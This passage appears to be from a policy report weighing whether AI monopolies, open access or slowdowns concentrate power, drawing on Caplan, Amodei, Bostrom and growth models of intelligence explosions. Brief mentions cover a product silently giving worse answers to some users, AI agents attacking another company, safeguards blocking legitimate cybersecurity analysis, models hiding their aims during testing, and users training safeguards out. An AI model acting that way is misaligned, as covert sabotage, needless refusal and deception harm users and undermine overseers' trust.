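Caplan thinks those successors changed course mainly because freer countries existed. People there were visibly richer and happier, and senior party officials were the most likely to see this for themselves. A government can cut itself off, as North Korea has, but it then stops learning from other countries and falls behind them. A totalitarian government that ruled the whole world could stagnate without any neighbour overtaking it.

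He called his estimates guesswork, but put the chance at 5 percent that a totalitarian world government would emerge within a thousand years and then last at least another thousand. He put it at 0.1 percent if the number of independent countries did not fall, and at 25 percent if it fell to one. Nearly all of his worry therefore concerns the loss of foreign rivals. A government that monopolised AI within its own borders, among free neighbours, would still face such rivals, which he saw as the main safeguard.

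Caplan also doubted that better surveillance would prolong such rule. After Stalin, jailing a few thousand dissidents a year was enough to keep the Soviet population afraid. The main danger to the regime came from party members who hid their doubts and later rose to the top. He thought brain scans or genetic testing might one day expose them. Amodei suggests that AI could similarly list everyone who disagrees with the government, even people who have never said so openly. If that worked, it would address the weakness Caplan identified, though ambitious officials would learn to satisfy the system.

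Succession might remain a problem even for a ruler with perfectly obedient AI. Someone has to inherit the right to give it orders, and an heir with doubts could liberalise the country faster than Gorbachev did, because no hard-line officials could obstruct him. A ruler could instead instruct the AI to keep enforcing his policies after his death. That would make the regime durable in a new way, but he would have to trust the AI to interpret his wishes correctly for decades.

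The number of rivals matters less than whether any of them is free. Amodei imagines several powers that have their own AI and cannot conquer each other, each repressing a population that has no powerful AI to defend itself. Caplan considered the same possibility, which George Orwell described in *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, and thought a few totalitarian states could be stable because none would make the others look bad.

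Domestic rivals check a government differently, by refusing its demands. Anthropic could reject the Pentagon's terms and survive, partly because it had other customers, and a judge could rule for the company even though the court had no frontier model. A monopoly on AI would remove companies that could refuse. Courts, newspapers and elections could remain, but a determined government would find them easier to overcome.

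### Can a monopoly protect itself?

Leicht thinks a government that controls chips and software can use its best AI models to keep others from catching up, whereas earlier rulers could not use their printing presses to stop other people from printing pamphlets. The models could look for signs that other developers were following closely, speed up the government's own research to widen the gap, and monitor how chips are made and used. Each of these makes control easier the next year, so a lockdown improvised in response to a security scare could become permanent.

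The size of the lead depends on how much AI speeds up AI research. Suppose a government starts four months ahead and its models let it work twice as fast as anyone else. Its lead grows by a month every month, so after 32 months it is three years ahead. Amodei guesses that a country three years behind could be like medieval swordsmen facing Second World War Marines. The calculation assumes that the followers cannot steal or copy the leader's work and get no comparable boost from their own AI. If everyone speeds up equally, the gap stays the same in months of research, and the followers cover it in less time.

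A government could also gain a monopoly through the chip supply, without forbidding anyone to train models. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes an American-led partnership of allied governments and companies that would get priority access, and perhaps eventually exclusive access, to the most advanced chips. After training its own models, the partnership would pass the chips to licensed users. The paper argues that the partnership would have better protection against spies, greater legitimacy and higher safety standards than private companies, but concedes that the number of frontier projects might fall from about four to one.

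Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who co-edited the book, suggested to Caplan that a country with a breakthrough in AI might use it to subjugate the rest. Caplan answered that modern communications made it very unlikely that the first mover could keep its monopoly long enough to do so. He was right that ideas spread fast, since Chinese and open-weight developers trail the leading American companies by months. But data centres can't be sent over the internet as ideas can, which is why Leicht's argument rests on chips.

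Leicht's case is much stronger inside one country than across the world. A government can inspect the data centres on its own territory and order companies to cooperate. It could stop foreign projects only with their governments' consent, or by sabotage or force, and no government controls the whole chip supply chain. Rivals who expected a permanent defeat would have good reason to steal the technology or attack before the lead became decisive.

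### Whom Amodei fears most

Amodei ranks holders by how dangerous he considers them, based on their access to AI, their existing political power and their record of repression.

The Chinese Communist Party comes first, because it combines strong AI, autocratic rule and a high-tech surveillance state. Democracies that are competitive in AI come second. Their laws normally prevent armies and intelligence services from turning on their own citizens, but AI tools need so few operators that a leader might get around those safeguards. Other non-democratic countries with large data centres come third. Their governments could seize the data centres and run advanced models there, but could not develop better ones. AI companies come last. They have the chips, the expertise and daily contact with up to hundreds of millions of users, but they lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure, and much of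 what building an autocracy requires would be illegal for them.

Amodei runs one of the companies he ranks last, and he admits that discussing them is awkward. The ranking also depends on whose freedom is at stake. He concedes that the Chinese people are the most likely victims of their government's AI. Repression within China does not by itself threaten people elsewhere, so an American worried mainly about losing her own rights could reasonably rank her own government first.

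Amodei's answer to the first danger is to give democracies the lead, within limits. *All Watched Over* (2026), an essay by an AI safety researcher, rejects the idea that the good side must be in charge and argues that "no party should have a monopoly on intelligence". It attributes American freedom to checks and balances rather than to the virtue of presidents, and doubts that centralised means can produce a decentralised future. Amodei partly agrees, since he wrote in June that neither governments nor companies could safely have full control of AI.

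### The case for state control

States already monopolise force, and many of their citizens are free. Early nation states disarmed warlords and aristocrats, as Leicht recounts, and later states took control of tanks, missiles and supercomputers. Danes can still vote out their government without owning missiles. On this view, an elected government should control frontier AI under the law, as it does other dangerous technologies.

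Bullock and colleagues give a reason to worry about a state that is too weak. They borrow the idea of a "narrow corridor" from Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who argue that liberty survives only where state and society balance each other. AI could push a country out of the corridor towards despotism. It could also empower private groups until the state can no longer govern, and a drone army is no better in a warlord's hands than in a president's.

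The comparison with missiles is limited because AI, unlike a missile, can read letters and staff a ministry. Laws restrain governments through the officers, clerks and police who act on them. If the government replaces those people with AI that obeys only its leader, a court can still rule against him, but fewer people will be able to enforce the ruling. Unless someone builds equivalent limits into the AI, the legal safeguard therefore depends on people's ability to refuse orders, which is disappearing according to the first step of the argument.

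Private control of AI also has an accountability problem, because voters can dismiss a government but not the board of an AI company. Amodei cites the East India Company, which took on many of the powers of a state, as a warning of how far a private firm can go. A few firms could agree to limit what everyone else's AI would do, without facing an election. But customers can switch between firms that still compete, and no AI company has a police force. A state that monopolised AI would have both the companies' technology and the power to imprison people.

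### What wide access would do

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, published in 2019, is the best-known argument against publishing the strongest models to keep power out of a few hands. The hypothesis is that at some level of technology, civilisation will almost certainly be devastated unless it leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. There, states have a limited ability to prevent crimes before they happen, the world has a limited ability to govern itself, and people have widely differing motives. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of humanity, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade.

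Bostrom's "easy nukes" thought experiment imagines that anyone could have built a nuclear bomb from common materials. In a passage quoted in the blog post *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, he considers how societies might respond, for instance by banning nuclear physics or getting rid of all glass, metal or sources of electric current. He says proving the hypothesis is not a main purpose of his paper.

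The more people who can build a weapon, the more likely it is that at least one of them will use it, just as a conspiracy is more likely to be exposed when it has more members. If a million people could each build a weapon that killed millions, and each had a one-in-a-million chance of using it in a given year, the chance of at least one attack that year would be about 63 percent. With a thousand such people, it would be 0.1 percent.

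Biology is the nearest real case. Amodei reports that by mid-2025 Anthropic's tests suggested language models might be doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several areas relevant to biological weapons. He also cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 companies that make DNA to order filled a request containing the sequence of the 1918 flu. He thinks an attack probably wouldn't happen as soon as one became widely possible, because people who want to kill at random rarely have the patience for months of laboratory work, but he doesn't want to rely on that.

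A company can block dangerous requests to models on its own servers. Anthropic does this with filters that add nearly 5 percent to the cost of running some models. Leicht points out that this approach will never work for open-weight models, because users can train the safeguards out. Governments could still restrict other things an attacker needs, such as made-to-order DNA, without controlling every model.

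Bostrom concludes that stabilising a vulnerable world would require much stronger preventive policing and global governance, which are close to the conditions Caplan fears most. Caplan wrote on the blog Econlib (2008) that people who turn to world government to handle catastrophic risks could be preparing the way for the greater danger of totalitarianism. *All Watched Over* similarly argues that although there really were Soviet spies in the McCarthy years and terrorists in the years when the NSA collected phone records, the loss of freedom was not worth it. This history is evidence that governments exploit real threats, but not of how large the next threat will be, and a biological weapon could kill far more people than a spy.

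Wide access may not protect citizens from their own government. Dwarkesh argues that AI multiplies whatever assets and authority people already have, and a government starts with a monopoly on violence. It can also use open models to monitor its cameras without any company's consent. A government with 100,000 suitable chips could do roughly 100,000 times as much with the same model as someone with one chip. Personal computers spread power because they became small and cheap, whereas frontier AI has moved into ever larger data centres. Open models could also help the third group in Amodei's ranking, governments that have data centres but no frontier developer.

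Open models are more useful against control over information than against physical force, since they do nothing to stop a police officer or a drone. Citizens could get answers that no ministry had edited, newspapers could examine leaked documents without asking a favoured company for access, and new developers could build on published work. Open models also make it harder for a government to keep AI to itself.

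### Four arrangements compared

The table compares the likely effects of each arrangement if it lasted. The entries are judgements based on the arguments above, because nobody has observed any of these arrangements with AI powerful enough to replace most soldiers and officials.

| Who holds the strongest AI | Domestic repression | Coups | Misuse by small groups | War |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One state | Greatest danger if legal limits fail, since no supplier can refuse and citizens have nothing comparable | One system to capture, and few people needed to capture it | Lowest risk, unless someone steals the model | Rivals may attack before the lead is decisive; afterwards the holder can coerce them |
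| Several states | Each can repress its own people, but free neighbours offer refuge and a comparison | Possible in each state, though a plotter in one does not gain control of the others | Low risk, with more places to steal from | Strong pressure to automate weapons; mutual deterrence may hold |
| A few firms | Firms can refuse a government, but it can press them one by one | Executives or engineers could plant backdoors; independent suppliers make this harder | Moderate risk, because firms can block requests and ban users, imperfectly | Depends mainly on which governments the firms supply |
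| Wide open-weight access | Surveillance remains possible, but control of information is harder | More potential plotters, but none with exclusive access | Greatest risk, because users can remove safeguards | States keep an advantage in chips, while more states and armed groups gain capable tools |

A monopoly on advanced AI carries the greatest risk of repression and coups, while wide access carries the greatest risk of misuse by small groups. Which is more dangerous overall depends on how destructive small groups could become and how well laws can bind a government that no longer needs many people. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly concludes that neither concentrated nor diffused access is automatically safe, and that the outcome depends on accountability and institutional limits. In *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?*, Schneier (2025) expects AI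 to strengthen whoever uses it, whether they want to spread power or centralise it.

Real arrangements mix these types. Open-weight models now trail those of the leading firms by a few months, which gives defenders time to fix weaknesses before everyone has the tools to exploit them. A longer delay would protect better against small groups but less well against the state.

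## How could slowing AI concentrate it?

A few companies came to dominate AI without any slowdown. Amodei, answering the investor Gavin Baker on X, wrote that AI tends to concentrate power for reasons unrelated to regulation, mainly because models improve as developers spend more on training them. Critics of a slowdown therefore have to show that it would leave power more concentrated than it would otherwise be. They describe eight ways this could happen, some of which favour a few firms, some the state and some foreign rivals.

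### Freezing the leaders in place

If every developer has to stop where it is, the company with the best model keeps its lead. David Bellamy, a scientist at the UAE-backed Institute of Foundation Models, made this point in NPR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*. He estimated that his institute's model was about six months behind OpenAI's and Anthropic's, and feared that a freeze would preserve the gap. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of Cohere, said a blanket slowdown arranged among companies would lock in the labs with the most compute, capital and customers. Both men work for competitors of the leading labs. Alvaro Bedoya, a Federal Trade Commission member under Biden who doesn't work for a competitor, told NPR that once incumbents lock up a market, their rivals can only sell themselves or close.

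The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* suggests that the leading AI companies have a motive to slow down together, which is that they could all spend less. Each new model is very expensive to train, and no company can cut back alone without letting another overtake it. Cartels often collapse because members cheat, but Amodei's plan would put outside evaluators in every company to check that it kept its commitments.

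Maya Mikhailov, who runs Savvi AI, adds in PYMNTS's *Experts Say Potential Frontier AI Slowdown Won’t Slow Adoption* that most business customers don't use the newest models, so the labs would earn more by selling the ones they have. That is a good reason to suspect the leaders' motives, but it also weakens Bellamy's prediction. If customers are happy with older models, a developer six months behind can still sell to them, and at a lower price.

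This route requires a freeze that binds followers as well as leaders. Amodei says Anthropic would prefer to limit only the best models and leave everyone catching up alone, which would hurt the frontier companies. Yet he had written in his September essay that coordinated pacing would buy time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". The two statements are compatible only if the essay was referring to the leaders' advantages over each other, and challengers have reason to ask which version he would put into law.

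A freeze on American companies alone would favour foreign ones. President Trump wrote that only China was happy about the idea. The American Conservative warns instead that an agreement with Beijing would rid Anthropic and OpenAI of cheap Chinese open-weight competitors. Either could happen, depending on whether the limits apply to China.

### Costs that small firms can't spread

Many safety rules cost roughly the same whatever the size of the company, because each one requires risk reports, auditors, secure facilities and lawyers. The burden is this fixed cost as a share of revenue. The table uses a cost of $50 million a year as an illustration, not as an estimate of what any actual law would cost.

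| Annual revenue | Burden if everyone must comply | Burden if firms below $500 million are exempt |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 50% | 0% |
| $500 million | 10% | 10% |
| $5 billion | 1% | 1% |
| $50 billion | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The Washington Examiner opinion article *Anthropic Armageddon* compares this to makers of patented drugs designing an approval process so expensive that no generic drug could reach the market. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research group fast.ai, considers licensing especially dangerous. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), he points out that a newcomer would need permission before it could even try to match the leaders. The licensing board would be unelected and possibly the most powerful group in the world, so every large company would want to capture it.

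Exemptions deal with much of the cost problem. Amodei notes that SB 53, a California AI safety law that Anthropic supported, exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue. This kind of threshold protects start-ups, but in the example above, a company that grew past it would go from paying nothing to paying a tenth of its revenue. Charges that rose gradually would avoid this. Revenue can also be a poor measure of capability, since a government-backed developer may have plenty of chips and few paying customers.

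An exemption based on size won't help if the rule demands something no developer can deliver. Howard argues that nobody can guarantee a general-purpose model will never do harm, any more than a manufacturer could guarantee it for a pen. A developer that had to give such a guarantee could offer its model only through a tightly controlled service, and publishing the parameters would become illegal in practice. Amodei wants officials to test open-weight models as they approach the frontier, and says good rules would still allow such models. Whether the rules would allow them depends on what the tests require.

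### The machinery of enforcement

*Pause For Thought*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, summarises an online debate about pausing AI that the charity Center for Effective Altruism hosted in 2023. The participants disagreed about nearly everything else, but they broadly accepted that governments would enforce a pause by monitoring high-performance chips at home and refusing to export them to countries that didn't take part. That means registers of who owns the chips, inspectors who can enter data centres, and perhaps chips that report how their owners use them.

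Registering large computing clusters, inspecting training runs, and halting illegal ones would all give officials powers they now lack. In an emergency, officials could use the register to find clusters to seize. Inspectors would learn what a company is building, and officials who can halt an illegal run could also halt a legal one by a developer that had annoyed them.

Howard thinks enforcement would have to extend beyond data centres. He quotes the AI policy expert Yo Shavit, who had designed a way of monitoring AI chips and warned that enforcing such rules completely would mean policing people's use of their own computers. Shavit found that unacceptable, but Howard considers it unavoidable because gaming computers contain suitable chips and volunteers could link them over the internet to train a model. Every chipmaker would also have to build in the monitoring, or people who wanted to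 avoid it would buy from one that hadn't.

Three years later, companies still train frontier models in enormous data centres, so a rule aimed at those would affect firms rather than households. Knowing where the chips are also wouldn't tell a government who attended a protest. But as training became more efficient, a forbidden model would need fewer chips. If it takes 50,000 today and better methods halve the number every year, about 50 would be enough after ten years. Officials would then have to give up the limit or start inspecting universities, small businesses and eventually homes. Enforcing a short slowdown would therefore add modestly to state power, while enforcing a long one could add a great deal.

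### Exempting soldiers and spies

Governments usually exempt their own armed forces from the rules they write for companies. The European Union's AI Act does not cover systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. During the Cold War, governments regulated civilian nuclear power strictly while building thousands of warheads. If a slowdown followed this pattern, only civilian AI development would slow, and the gap between the state's AI and the public's would grow every year.

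The effect of a military exemption depends on whether it covers using models or training them. If it covers only use, officials get existing models that the public may not have, much as a few approved organisations did for several days in June. If it covers training, the state's models keep improving while everyone else's do not. The American government owns no leading developer, so it would have to hire one. The exemption could therefore strengthen that company as well as the state, because its engineers would gain experience with models that competitors were forbidden to build.

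Legislators could apply the same limit to everyone, but outsiders can't easily check a secret military project. Foreign governments have more reason than domestic regulators to insist on checks, because neither Washington nor Beijing would gain much from a treaty that let the other's military continue its work. Amodei wrote, as quoted by NPR, that a deal with China must be verifiable beyond doubt or so limited that cheating would not be "militarily existential". A deal of the limited kind might leave military AI largely unrestricted, which would keep this route to concentrated power open.

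### Keeping the best models indoors

When Musk endorsed Amodei's plan, he added that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India. The developers, and any officials they briefed, would then be using newer models than the public.

Howard warned about this in 2023. Someone who holds the full model can retrain it, study how it works inside and use it to build the next one, while a customer gets only the answers the company allows. He predicted that people who wanted power would respond by stealing models or getting jobs at the companies and government departments that had them.

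Konwinski (2026) argues in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* that a company that controls access can also come to see itself as the technology's governor. His example is an Anthropic policy under which its product could silently give worse answers to users who seemed to be training a competing system. Anthropic dropped the policy after researchers complained. Konwinski, who co-founded the software company Databricks, objects less to the policy than to Anthropic's belief that it was entitled to set it.

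Restrictions on AI models can hurt the people they are supposed to protect. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Hugging Face could not use Anthropic's models to analyse the attack because the models' safeguards blocked questions about cybersecurity. It instead used GLM, an open-weight Chinese model, as The American Conservative recounts.

Amodei's plan would slow work inside the companies too. His evaluators would examine training as well as finished models, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) also proposes speed limits on recursive self-improvement. If those limits worked, insiders would have to wait like everyone else. But the limits would be much harder to enforce than limits on release, because releases are public and almost nobody can see what a company runs internally. Under political pressure, a slowdown could easily shrink to the limits that outsiders can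 check, which are the ones that affect the public. However, companies and officials already hold models back, so a slowdown would be responsible only for the additional delay.

### A jump when the pause ends

Chips keep getting faster and cheaper during a pause on training large models. AI researcher Nora Belrose argued in the 2023 debate that if a pause ended all at once, AI would leap forward because developers could train on much better hardware. Specialists call the unused capacity a compute overhang. Belrose thought a sudden leap could leave immense power with one or a few AI systems. It would also deprive safety researchers of the intermediate models on which they might have learned to correct mistakes.

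Better training methods could make the jump larger still, since Alexander expected a pause to slow work on them only slightly. The size of the jump depends on the length of the pause:

Jump in effective compute = growth in chips × growth in efficiency

If the stock of chips and the efficiency of training methods each doubled every year, a six-month pause would end with twice the effective compute (1.41 × 1.41), and a two-year pause with 16 times as much (4 × 4). Without a pause, developers might have reached the same level, but gradually. After a pause, whoever had collected the most chips could use them all at once, and smaller competitors would have no time to respond.

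These growth rates are only illustrative, and a pause might lower them. Companies would have less reason to buy chips they couldn't use for training, although they could still use them to serve customers. Regulators could also raise the limit in steps instead of lifting it all at once. One reader of Belrose's post, *AI pause will likely backfire*, called her version of the proposal a straw man, because supporters wanted a pause as a stop-gap until international rules were ready. If those rules replaced the pause directly, the limits would not all end at once.

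Belrose also assumed that progress would be fairly gradual without a pause. That was reasonable in 2023, but Amodei now reports that recursive self-improvement has drastically sped up progress, so a jump could come even without a pause. Pacing is partly meant to prevent such a jump. Because it lets training continue, it would also leave less capacity unused than a pause would.

A pause in only some countries could let a foreign rival take the lead. Belrose, quoted in Astral Codex Ten, predicted that governments outside the pause would encourage investment in AI to get ahead, and that the least cautious researchers would join labs based there, perhaps working remotely.

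### A pause that never ends

Matthew Barnett, another participant in the debate, was more worried about a pause that nobody lifted. He estimated a 10 to 50 percent chance of open-ended legal restrictions that would delay advanced AI by more than ten years. Governments have often made temporary bans permanent. For example, Germany's three-month halt to nuclear power after the 2011 Fukushima accident became part of a complete phase-out. A pause on AI might be especially likely to become permanent because a model could hide its aims during testing, so officials who demanded proof that it was safe might never get it.

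Enforcing a pause would get harder over time. Barnett noted that, on one estimate of the brain's computing power, training a human-level AI might take only about $1 million of computation once the methods were good enough. Any country that left the agreement could become enormously rich. Governments have failed to get rid of tax havens, and the rewards for breaking an AI ban would be far larger. He concluded that only something close to a world government, with a police force able to watch researchers everywhere, could sustain a pause for more than a few decades. He didn't accuse supporters of a pause of wanting that, and he was open to licensing.

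Alexander called it "silly" to worry about world dictatorship. International agreements usually fail because countries don't sign them or don't keep them, as happened with the Kyoto climate treaty. He thought many voters would support a ban on giant AI models, but not one that interfered with their laptops. David Manheim, who favoured a pause tied to new regulation, pointed out that treaties on arms and on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer had done some good without leading to tyranny. On Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson's blog, one reader noted that countries had largely controlled nuclear weapons without a world government, and another answered that the ingredients of a bomb are much scarcer than those of AI.

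Alexander is probably right that a worldwide pause would collapse before it produced a world government. But Barnett's claim is about what it would take to prevent that collapse, so Alexander's point doesn't refute it. In the forecasting model Alexander used, even drastic limits on computing could not delay advanced AI beyond about 2070. A failed pause could still end in the jump Belrose warns of. Permanent tyranny is unlikely, but Caplan's worry about a world with only one government is a reason not to dismiss the danger.

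### Rules that mean what officials want

A law against dangerous AI has to define danger, and Dwarkesh argues that the terms safety advocates use, such as "catastrophic risk" and "autonomy risk", are so vague that an ambitious leader could make them mean anything. Officials could call a model manipulative for telling users that the president's tariffs are a mistake, or a threat to national security for refusing to help with mass surveillance. They could even forbid developers to give a model its own sense of right and wrong, arguing that a model able to refuse orders poses an autonomy risk. Such a ban would be especially harmful if AI replaced soldiers and officials, because the machines would be unable to refuse orders as a person could.

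His evidence is that the Pentagon threatened Anthropic with two laws written for other purposes. One was written to keep parts from the Chinese company Huawei out of military equipment, and the other to keep factories running during the Korean War. He expects officials to do worse with a law written for AI.

A slowdown adopted in an emergency might also outlast it. In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), the economic historian Robert Higgs argued that the American government grew mainly through the two world wars and the Great Depression. After each crisis it gave up much of its new power but never all of it, which Higgs called a ratchet effect. According to Econlib, surveillance followed the same pattern after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The Mercatus Center's *The Political Economy of Crisis Opportunism* attributes the ratchet to opportunists inside and outside government. If an AI licensing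 office were created, its staff and the companies it sheltered from competition would probably defend it.

The Korean War law is a good example of the ratchet. Congress let part of it lapse after the war, but Hegseth could still threaten an AI company with the rest more than seventy years later. Three crises in one country are a good reason to write an expiry date into the law, though they can't show that every emergency power survives.

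Precise wording would help, but a writer in Lawfare warns that definitions based on today's AI may not fit tomorrow's very different models. Legislators who define AI narrowly will have to keep updating the law, but defining it broadly to avoid this will give officials the pretext that Dwarkesh fears.

Dwarkesh thinks the strongest objection to his view is that no government will leave such a powerful technology unregulated, and that rules could solve real coordination problems. He admits that he doesn't know how to design a regulator that a would-be despot couldn't use. He would rather ban specific destructive uses and restrict what the government itself may do with AI. Amodei has more faith in institutions and argues that fair procedures can spread power, just as courts protect vulnerable people better than mobs do. The events of 2026 give Amodei some support, because the lack of a special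 AI law didn't stop officials from punishing Anthropic and blocking its models. A narrow law with a right of appeal could limit officials' discretion, but only if it replaced the powers they already have instead of adding to them.

### How much depends on the design

This table ranks the routes by how much they depend on a policy's design, from most to least. The order is a judgement.

| Route | Who gains most | What would weaken it |
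|---|---|---|
| Compliance costs | A few firms | Exemptions and charges that rise with size |
| Freeze | A few firms; foreign rivals if they are not bound | Limits on the leaders only |
| Jump after a pause | Whoever has the most chips, at home or abroad | Pacing, or lifting limits in steps |
| Indefinite pause | States, and possibly a world authority | A fixed end date that is hard to extend |
| Limits on release | A few firms and the officials they work with | Equal limits on internal use, with outside checks |
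| Military exemption | The state and its contractors | One limit for everyone, verified by other countries |
| Vague rules | The state | Narrow definitions, appeals and expiry dates |
| Enforcement | The state | Monitoring only the largest data centres |

Legislators could largely close the first two routes with a few clauses. An end date would formally rule out an indefinite pause, but a later government could extend it. Limits on internal use and on armies are easy to write but hard to check. Narrow definitions help only while officials respect them and courts can enforce them. Enforcement comes last because every binding slowdown needs some of it, and good design can reduce it but not eliminate it.

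Most of the ways a slowdown could concentrate power in a few firms are therefore easier to prevent than the ways it could concentrate power in the state. The smaller companies NPR interviewed have a serious complaint about a badly written slowdown law, but better drafting could address most of it. Dwarkesh's complaint would remain even with good drafting, because it is about the people who would apply the law.

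## When would slowing AI spread power instead?

Fast progress may concentrate power more than a slowdown would. Frontier models keep getting more expensive to train, a small lead can grow once AI does AI research, and a race gives governments a reason to take control of AI development.

The cost of developing advanced AI is already a problem. In *Beyond Monoliths*, Quirke, Oozeer and colleagues (2025) argue that a few firms take most of the profits because training requires so much compute, data is scarce, and competition for staff is fierce. The compute used in notable frontier training runs has grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010, according to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, so a developer that can't keep increasing its spending soon falls behind.

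A cap on the leaders would stop that climb, and better training methods would then make the capped level cheaper to reach. *The Closing Window* (Peter Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At those rates, a rival could match a $1 billion training run a year later for about $17 million to $333 million.

### A six-month lead

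Suppose two companies each gain one point of capability a month, and the leader is six points ahead.

| Policy | Time for the follower to reach the leader's starting level | Leader's remaining advantage |
|---|---|---|
| No slowdown | 6 months | 6 points |
| Everyone stops for a year, then resumes | 18 months | 6 points |
| Everyone works at half speed | 12 months | 6 points |
| Only the leader stops | 6 months | None |

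Only a limit on the leader removes its lead. A freeze on everyone preserves the gap between the leader and the follower, as Bellamy feared, and halving everyone's speed doubles the time the follower needs to cover that gap.

Growth may not stay steady, however, because AI is doing more of the research that improves AI. Anthropic reported that in August 2026 AI completed 26 percent of the company's research and development with only high-level human supervision, up from 1 percent in March. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, warn in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that such automation could squeeze years of progress into months. A state with a modest military lead could then gain a decisive one.

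One simple way to represent this feedback is to let capability, *c*, grow at a rate equal to its own square:

dc/dt = c², which gives c(t) = c₀ / (1 − c₀t)

Here c₀ is the starting capability and *t* is time. If the leader starts at 1, the follower starts at 0.8, and one unit of time is two years, the follower is again six months behind.

| | Leader | Follower | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0.8 | 1.25 |
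| Full speed, time 0.9 (about 22 months) | 10 | 2.86 | 3.5 |
| Half speed, time 0.9 (about 22 months) | 1.82 | 1.25 | 1.45 |
| Half speed, time 1.8 (about 43 months) | 10 | 2.86 | 3.5 |

After 22 months, the slowdown seems to have worked, since the leader is only 1.45 times as capable as the follower instead of 3.5 times. But when the leader eventually reaches 10, the ratio is 3.5 again. Under this growth rule, 1/c falls at the same rate for both companies, so the difference between the follower's 1/c and the leader's stays at 0.25. That gives:

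Ratio = 1 + 0.25 × the leader's capability

Speed doesn't appear in the formula, so slowing both companies equally doesn't by itself narrow the lead at any given level of capability, though it does give more time (21 months in this example). A stricter limit on the leader does narrow the lead. If only the leader works at half speed, the follower catches up after a year, when both are at 1.33.

### How fast would a lead grow?

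The square in the formula is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it. This table shows the same starting gap under milder growth.

| Growth rate | Ratio when the leader reaches 10 | Ratio when the leader reaches 100 |
|---|---|---|
| c (ordinary exponential growth) | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| c^1.5 | 1.9 | 4.8 |
| c² | 3.5 | 26 |

A lead grows in relative terms only if growth is faster than exponential. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* illustrates this with two economies on the same accelerating path, one of them one unit of time ahead. After one more unit of time, the leader's economy goes from about 20 times the size of the follower's to about 150 times.

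Whether AI research would accelerate like this is uncertain. Chan and colleagues rely on a measure called returns to research effort. When it is above 1, the growing AI workforce more than makes up for new ideas getting harder to find, and progress accelerates. Historical data from three areas of AI research gave central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9. If those values held after full automation and nothing else slowed research, progress would become ten times faster within about 18 months. But the data are limited, and a shortage of chips for experiments could prevent the acceleration.

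The philosopher Toby Ord (2026) gives more reasons for caution in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. Taken literally, the formula makes the leader infinitely capable at time 1, which Ord doubts anyone in the field expects, so it can only describe part of the path. In a standard economic model that he adapts to AI efficiency, the exponent stays below 2 because researchers duplicate each other's work and good ideas get harder to find. The c² example is therefore steeper than that model allows, though AI that became more intelligent as well as more efficient might improve faster than the model predicts.

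Ord also stresses "generation time", the time one round of improvement takes. Growth can become nearly vertical only if that time shrinks towards zero, and Chan and colleagues note that training runs can take three months or more. Requiring a minimum interval between generations would therefore rule out the most extreme growth, although each generation could still bring a large improvement.

### Copying changes the result

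The model's largest omission is that followers learn from leaders. They read published research, hire people who know the methods, train on the leader's answers and sometimes steal. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that the best open models were four months behind the best closed ones in May 2026.

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) applies the c² formula to national economies. It finds that the most convincing objection to one country outgrowing the rest is that others could copy its technology. It tentatively concludes that the leading AI country could still outgrow everyone else, but only with a large, coordinated effort to stop that technology from spreading. The country's own companies would resist this effort because they compete to sell the technology abroad.

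An equal slowdown can also narrow the lead by giving the follower more time to copy the leader. Suppose copying closes about 4 percent of the remaining gap each month, however fast original research moves. In the accelerating model, when the leader reaches a capability of 10, it is 1.8 times as capable as the follower if research runs at full speed, and 1.3 times as capable if research runs at half speed.

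An equal slowdown therefore spreads capability if it slows research more than it slows copying. A slowdown with strict secrecy could concentrate it. Daniel Kokotajlo's team at the AI Futures Project has proposed delaying superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) until 2040. Kokotajlo would require companies to publish how they train their models. He argues in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* that slower research and full transparency would naturally let other companies and countries catch up. Publishing would give away the companies' most valuable secrets, so he expects governments would have to force them to do it.

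The model also assumes that both companies have similar resources. A leader with more chips would grow faster than the formula predicts, and it could use a temporary advantage to buy up chip materials and power sites, file patents or influence regulation. But a rival government might sabotage the leader. And an AI system that is 3.5 times as capable doesn't give its owner 3.5 times as much power, because the gain in power depends on what the extra capability can do. A small lead might be enough to break into a rival's computers, but even a large one might do little to help a company build factories faster.

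### Racing towards state control

In November 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do roughly any mental work a person can. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race to superintelligence would endanger the democracy that supporters of the race want to defend.

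Supporters of a race assume that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman reply that the few people controlling it would then have a similar advantage over everyone else in their own country. The race would also force them to work quickly and in secret, so the public would have no say in which orders the system should refuse. The Manhattan Project is a discouraging precedent. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* notes that the public never got to debate whether to build, test or drop the bomb.

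According to the same paper, a state-run AI project is very unlikely because of its cost, the legal obstacles and the government's limited ability to run one. The paper describes a partnership with companies as more likely, and predicts that the expense and the need for allies' support would bring public debate. But a partnership could still concentrate control. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points out that a government could get much the same result as nationalisation without owning the companies.

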